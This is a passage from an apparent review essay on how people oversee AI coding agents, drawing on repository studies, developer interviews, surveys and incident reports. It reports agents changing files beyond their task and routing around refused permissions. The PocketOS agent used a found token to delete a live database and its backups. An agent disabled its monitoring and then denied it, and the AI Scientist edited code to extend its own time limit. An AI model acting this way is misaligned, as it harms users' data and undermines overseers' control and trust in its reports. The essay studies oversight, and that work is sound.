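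Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, use the term "reviewability" for how well a pull request equips a reviewer to check it. A reviewable pull request has a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence and a responsible person who can answer questions. Even a correct change can still take hours to approve if nobody can explain why it is needed. In their survey, 78 percent of reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

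Repository data suggest that projects are protecting their reviewers' time. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found that projects merged one-time contributors' pull requests at a rate 18 percent lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories. About three quarters of these policies required human involvement, and half required disclosure. Disclosure would also improve the research, which identifies agents mainly by their account names and other visible traces. Code that a person generated with AI and submitted under their own name counts as human-written, which can hide real differences between human-written and agent-written code.

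### Errors that survive the merge

A merge shows only that a person or an automatic rule accepted the change. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked what happened to agent-written pull requests that popular projects had merged between December 2024 and July 2025. They had a full 30 days of post-merge history for 4,505 of these pull requests.

The first measure counted a merged change as needing a fix if a later pull request was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. This was true of 22.9 percent of merged changes. But developers often edit the same file for unrelated reasons, so human checkers and an AI model then judged whether each later change fixed something the earlier one had introduced. That reduced the figure to 4.5 percent, though spot checks suggested that about one in ten of the AI model's positive judgments was wrong.

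In the period for which the researchers had both kinds of changes, fixes followed 3.7 percent of agent-written changes and 2.3 percent of human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

The amount of recorded review didn't reliably predict which changes would need fixing. Across all repositories, the changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review than the others. Within a repository, however, a change with ten times as many review comments and other review entries had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix. This is presumably because difficult changes tend to attract more discussion and also contain more mistakes, so comparing heavily and lightly reviewed changes can't show how much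 review helps.

Some problems go unfixed. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used an automatic code checker to compare Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. Most of the new problems it flagged were "code smells," patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The researchers concluded that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of good code.

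The share of merged changes that later get a fix depends on how many errors reviewers miss and how many of those someone later finds. If 9 percent of merged changes contain an error and people fix half of those within a month, 4.5 percent of merged changes will get a fix in that time. The result is the same if 45 percent contain an error and people fix one in ten. People could also make more fixes to agents' code because they examine it more closely after a merge, even if it contains no more errors. Neither the share of merged changes with an error nor the share that get a fix includes the errors reviewers caught before the merge, which are needed to calculate a detection rate.

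Researchers could estimate that rate by having specialists search for errors in a random sample of pull requests, as first submitted, and checking which of those errors the original reviewers had caught. The specialists would be expensive and would miss some errors too. But unlike the experiments with planted errors, such an audit would measure detection when errors are as rare as in ordinary work and reviewers don't know they're being studied.

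## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

A log can show that a developer approved a change in four seconds, but not why. An interviewer can ask whether the developer trusted the agent, was in a hurry or couldn't follow the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June 2026, Microsoft researchers held hour-long interviews with 17 developers. Of the 17, 12 used agents every day and 12 worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they concern agents that are now more than a year old.

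### What developers do before, during and after a run

Much of the supervision took place before the agent started. Some developers put a lot of work into standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, while others left every setting at its default. Many planned the work with the agent, questioning its design and splitting large tasks into pieces they could test separately. One developer wrote the crucial lines of code when the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed. Developers did this early work partly to have less to review and repair later, but they couldn't always tell in advance how much detail the agent would need.

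Hardly anyone watched the agent work. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent finished quickly and a glance was enough. Developers who did notice trouble during a run relied on rough signs, such as the run taking unusually long. One developer found that a confused agent didn't recover when given the right information, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The scheduling model described earlier assumes that work resumes from the last good step. If a correction often means starting over, interrupting the agent saves less time than the model predicts.

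Developers talked most about reviewing the work afterward, which they found laborious for two reasons. They hadn't written the code, so they understood it only superficially. One spent quite a while working out how to change something as small as a font size. They also had to review the code again after every correction, because the agent might have changed something else. If a change takes 20 minutes to read and the agent needs three corrections, the developer reads it four times, for a total of 80 minutes. Showing only what has changed since the last reading would save much of that time, as long as the earlier reading was sound.

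Developers said more about review than about planning in the interviews, but that doesn't establish that review takes more effort. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so the clear division into stages partly reflects those questions.

How carefully people reviewed code depended on what it was for. One developer, whose colleagues made decisions based on how the code worked, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let agents run freely on prototypes needed only for a demonstration.

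### Four shortcuts

To save time, many developers judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One looked only at the plan and the result. *Plan-Then-Execute* gives little support to this habit, since its participants trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee the tests. Such a guarantee is hard to give. In the billing program experiment, the supplied tests passed because none of them included a refund.

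A third habit was skimming. One developer glanced at the name and inputs of each function, then checked that the agent's actions matched its stated reasons. This can expose an unnecessary function, but it can miss a misunderstanding of the task, because the agent's reasons and actions may both follow from it. Another developer asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large change, which made missing parts easier to see, provided the diagram was accurate.

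Developers trusted the agent more when they knew less about the subject. One shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit." Reading every line therefore doesn't ensure that a developer has checked whether the code is correct. Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but not if both would overlook the same rule.

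The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. They may be right, but the interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut let through. The participants also delegated fairly small tasks, and people who delegate a week's work may need other methods.

### Agents that exceed the task but not their permissions

*Let the Agent Do It?*, from October 2026, examines permission in more detail. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the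 code, and shipping it if it worked when tested.

Respondents probably overstated their caution in these answers. In the survey, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. When Yan's participants had to set a rule about private information, most chose "ask" and then approved most of the requests. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because Yan's participants weren't software practitioners and the data were imaginary. Still, what people say they would refuse is weak evidence of what they will do when an agent asks for permission.

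Several interviewees described agents making changes the task didn't call for, a problem that a permission prompt can't solve. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had added extra files and edited the project's introduction. Neither agent had broken a rule, because the software checked whether the agent was allowed to write to a folder, not whether the task required it, which was what the users cared about.

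Final review can catch this kind of overreach if the software lists every file that changed. A reviewer who opens only the project they asked about would miss it.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the alternative was harmless. A person who refuses to let an agent open a password file might mean "leave that file alone" or "do nothing that needs the password." The researchers recommend that software let people say which they mean. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve requests because they are tired rather than satisfied.

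In the survey, 42 percent of practitioners sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or read less of it because of time, fatigue or too much information, yet 58 percent wanted a permanent log. These answers are compatible, because someone who never reads the log on an ordinary day may badly need it after a failure.

### What checking requires people to know

The developers' shortcuts worked worst on the subjects they knew least about. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, examines that problem in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing whether agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary research tasks in a way other scientists would accept. Passi also co-wrote the June study and the paper on skill loss discussed earlier, so agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation.

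In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly, then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so they would have passed a check of the result alone. The team reviewed the procedure and found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

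Suppose three flies move at 8, 12 and 16 millimeters per second. The group's average is 12, and an agent that uses only the middle fly also gets 12. If the fastest fly had moved at 25, the average would be 15, but the agent would still report 12. To recognize the mistake in the first case, a reviewer has to know how scientists calculate such averages and find the step where the agent did something else. Testing the agent on a second set of flies with a known average might have exposed the mistake without anyone reading the procedure. That check is possible for a test task, but not in real research, where nobody knows the answer yet.

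Finding the relevant step can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Another task was to decide from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, checked this work in progress with a simple plot. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so when one line on the plot rises, the other should fall. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the agent has labeled any steps. Ryo could see this in seconds because he knew how flies walk.

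The same plot might not show a subtler error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the code runs without errors. The labels are wrong only around the moments when the leg lands or lifts, so the shift would hardly change an estimate of how much time the leg spends on the ground. But it could spoil a study of exactly when a fly reacts to a light. To catch it, a reviewer has to know that the two languages count differently and what the labels are for.

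Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring, but the team examined the agents' outputs and logs after running them instead of watching continuously. The example is better evidence for a well-chosen checkpoint, where an expert looks at one revealing intermediate result, than for following a live trace.

The team also disagreed about how much to tell the agent beforehand. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added the intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, leaving the agent only to assemble what the scientists had already worked out. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

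Outside a test, it is fine to give the agent the solution if that produces good work, but the scientist has to foresee which steps the agent will get wrong. Writing "average each fly separately" prevents the error with the single fly, but a scientist who takes that step for granted may not think to mention it.

### Surveys of review capacity

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how widespread these difficulties are. The LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026 surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies think they need more of it. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders…*, reports the main results:

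| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Code review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it | 82% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-written changes as well as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
| The organization relies on agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
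| The organization tracks defects that reach users | 22% |

Most respondents say that people still review the code, but few are sure that reviewers understand it. Asked about their own understanding, 58 percent said they understood the code's purpose but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. The interviewed developers described similar shortcuts.

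Sixty-eight percent of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, which is a problem for any plan to review only the riskiest work. Kerner reports that CodeRabbit itself ships most low-risk changes without human review. A company that does this has to sort changes correctly first, and it needs to track the defects that reach users to find out whether its sorting works.

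Sonar, another company with a commercial interest, sells code-checking tools. It surveyed its own user community and other developers, and its results are less reassuring about how often people check AI-written code. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports over 1,100 responses. Sonar says only 48 percent reported always verifying AI-written code before saving it to a project, and 38 percent said such code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

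The 48 percent is compatible with LeadDev's 82 percent, because a developer who checks nine changes out of ten reviews "most" of them but doesn't "always" verify. Both figures are far above the 16 percent of agent-written pull requests on GitHub with a recorded human review. Unrecorded reading could explain part of that gap, as could the difference between companies and small public projects. People may also overstate how much they check.

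### What 290 failure reports can show

Incident reports are a better source for what happens when checking fails. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 accounts, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Most (205) were problem reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. Only 158 described confirmed harm, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't been shown to cause harm.

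Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. At least six reports involved both. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

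The software around the agent contributed to 218 of the 290 reports and the model's own mistakes to 168, with many reports counted under more than one cause. These counts don't show that careless users matter only half as much as faulty software, because people who file a problem report usually want the company to fix its product and so have reason to describe its failings more fully than their own. The researchers also built a file system to address these failings. They worked out the causes by hand on 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

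The collection can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody knows the total number of sessions, including those without incidents. It contains 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but the more popular product would attract more reports even if both were equally safe.

Automatic approval played a part in 28 percent of the reports, but because of the same gap, this figure isn't evidence for or against the usefulness of approval prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. If that had been true of every product throughout the period, about a quarter of the reports would involve automatic approval even if prompts prevented nothing. The real share of sessions without checks is unknown, and people who turn off the checks may also give their agents longer or riskier work.

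The reports also can't show how many failures each design prevented. A person who refuses a dangerous deletion loses no files and usually has nothing to post. Suppose two groups each face 1,000 dangerous requests, and one refuses 140 while the other refuses 600. The first group suffers 860 failures and the second 400, but a reader who sees only a handful of posts about those failures can't tell which group they came from.

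### Which check could have caught it in time?

A single incident can still show whether a check would have come early enough. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, along with the backups stored beside it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. It found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which the company hadn't realized allowed such a deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

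Some of these details are uncertain. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that part of the story comes from the agent's own account. Such accounts can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened its monitoring and then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Incident collections can also preserve an early version of events. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions significant data loss, but The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back.

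A plan shown before the run would probably not have helped PocketOS, because the agent decided on the deletion only after it hit the login problem. Final review would have come too late. Someone reading the trace live might have noticed the agent picking up a token it had no reason to use, but the deletion took only nine seconds. Automatic monitoring can also be too slow. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has done.

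Approval immediately before the deletion would have come at the right time, but whether it would have worked depends on the prompt. A request to delete a volume with a long identification number looks harmless in the middle of work on a test system. A warning such as "This deletes the live database and its backups" would have made the danger clear. Two other measures wouldn't have depended on anyone's attention: a token that couldn't delete volumes, and a cloud provider that delayed deletions for a day. The founder blamed both the agent and the provider, Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

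A much smaller slip caused one of the losses that Zhong and colleagues collected. An agent tried to delete a file named "~". On a command line, an unprotected tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. An approval prompt with the exact command would have shown the error, but probably only an experienced user would have noticed it, especially if the agent had said it was removing a stray file. With staging, the user would have seen all their personal files listed for deletion. A final review would have been easier to get right than an approval, provided the deletion hadn't yet taken effect.

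In the last case, a system broke a limit but lost no data. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system designed to run experiments and write up the results. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reader of the finished paper would have had no reason to suspect this. A reviewer with a list of code changes could have found the edited line, and could have waited until the end to look, since the delay would have wasted only computing time. A limit enforced by a separate program, outside the files the system could edit, would have held whether or not anyone was checking.
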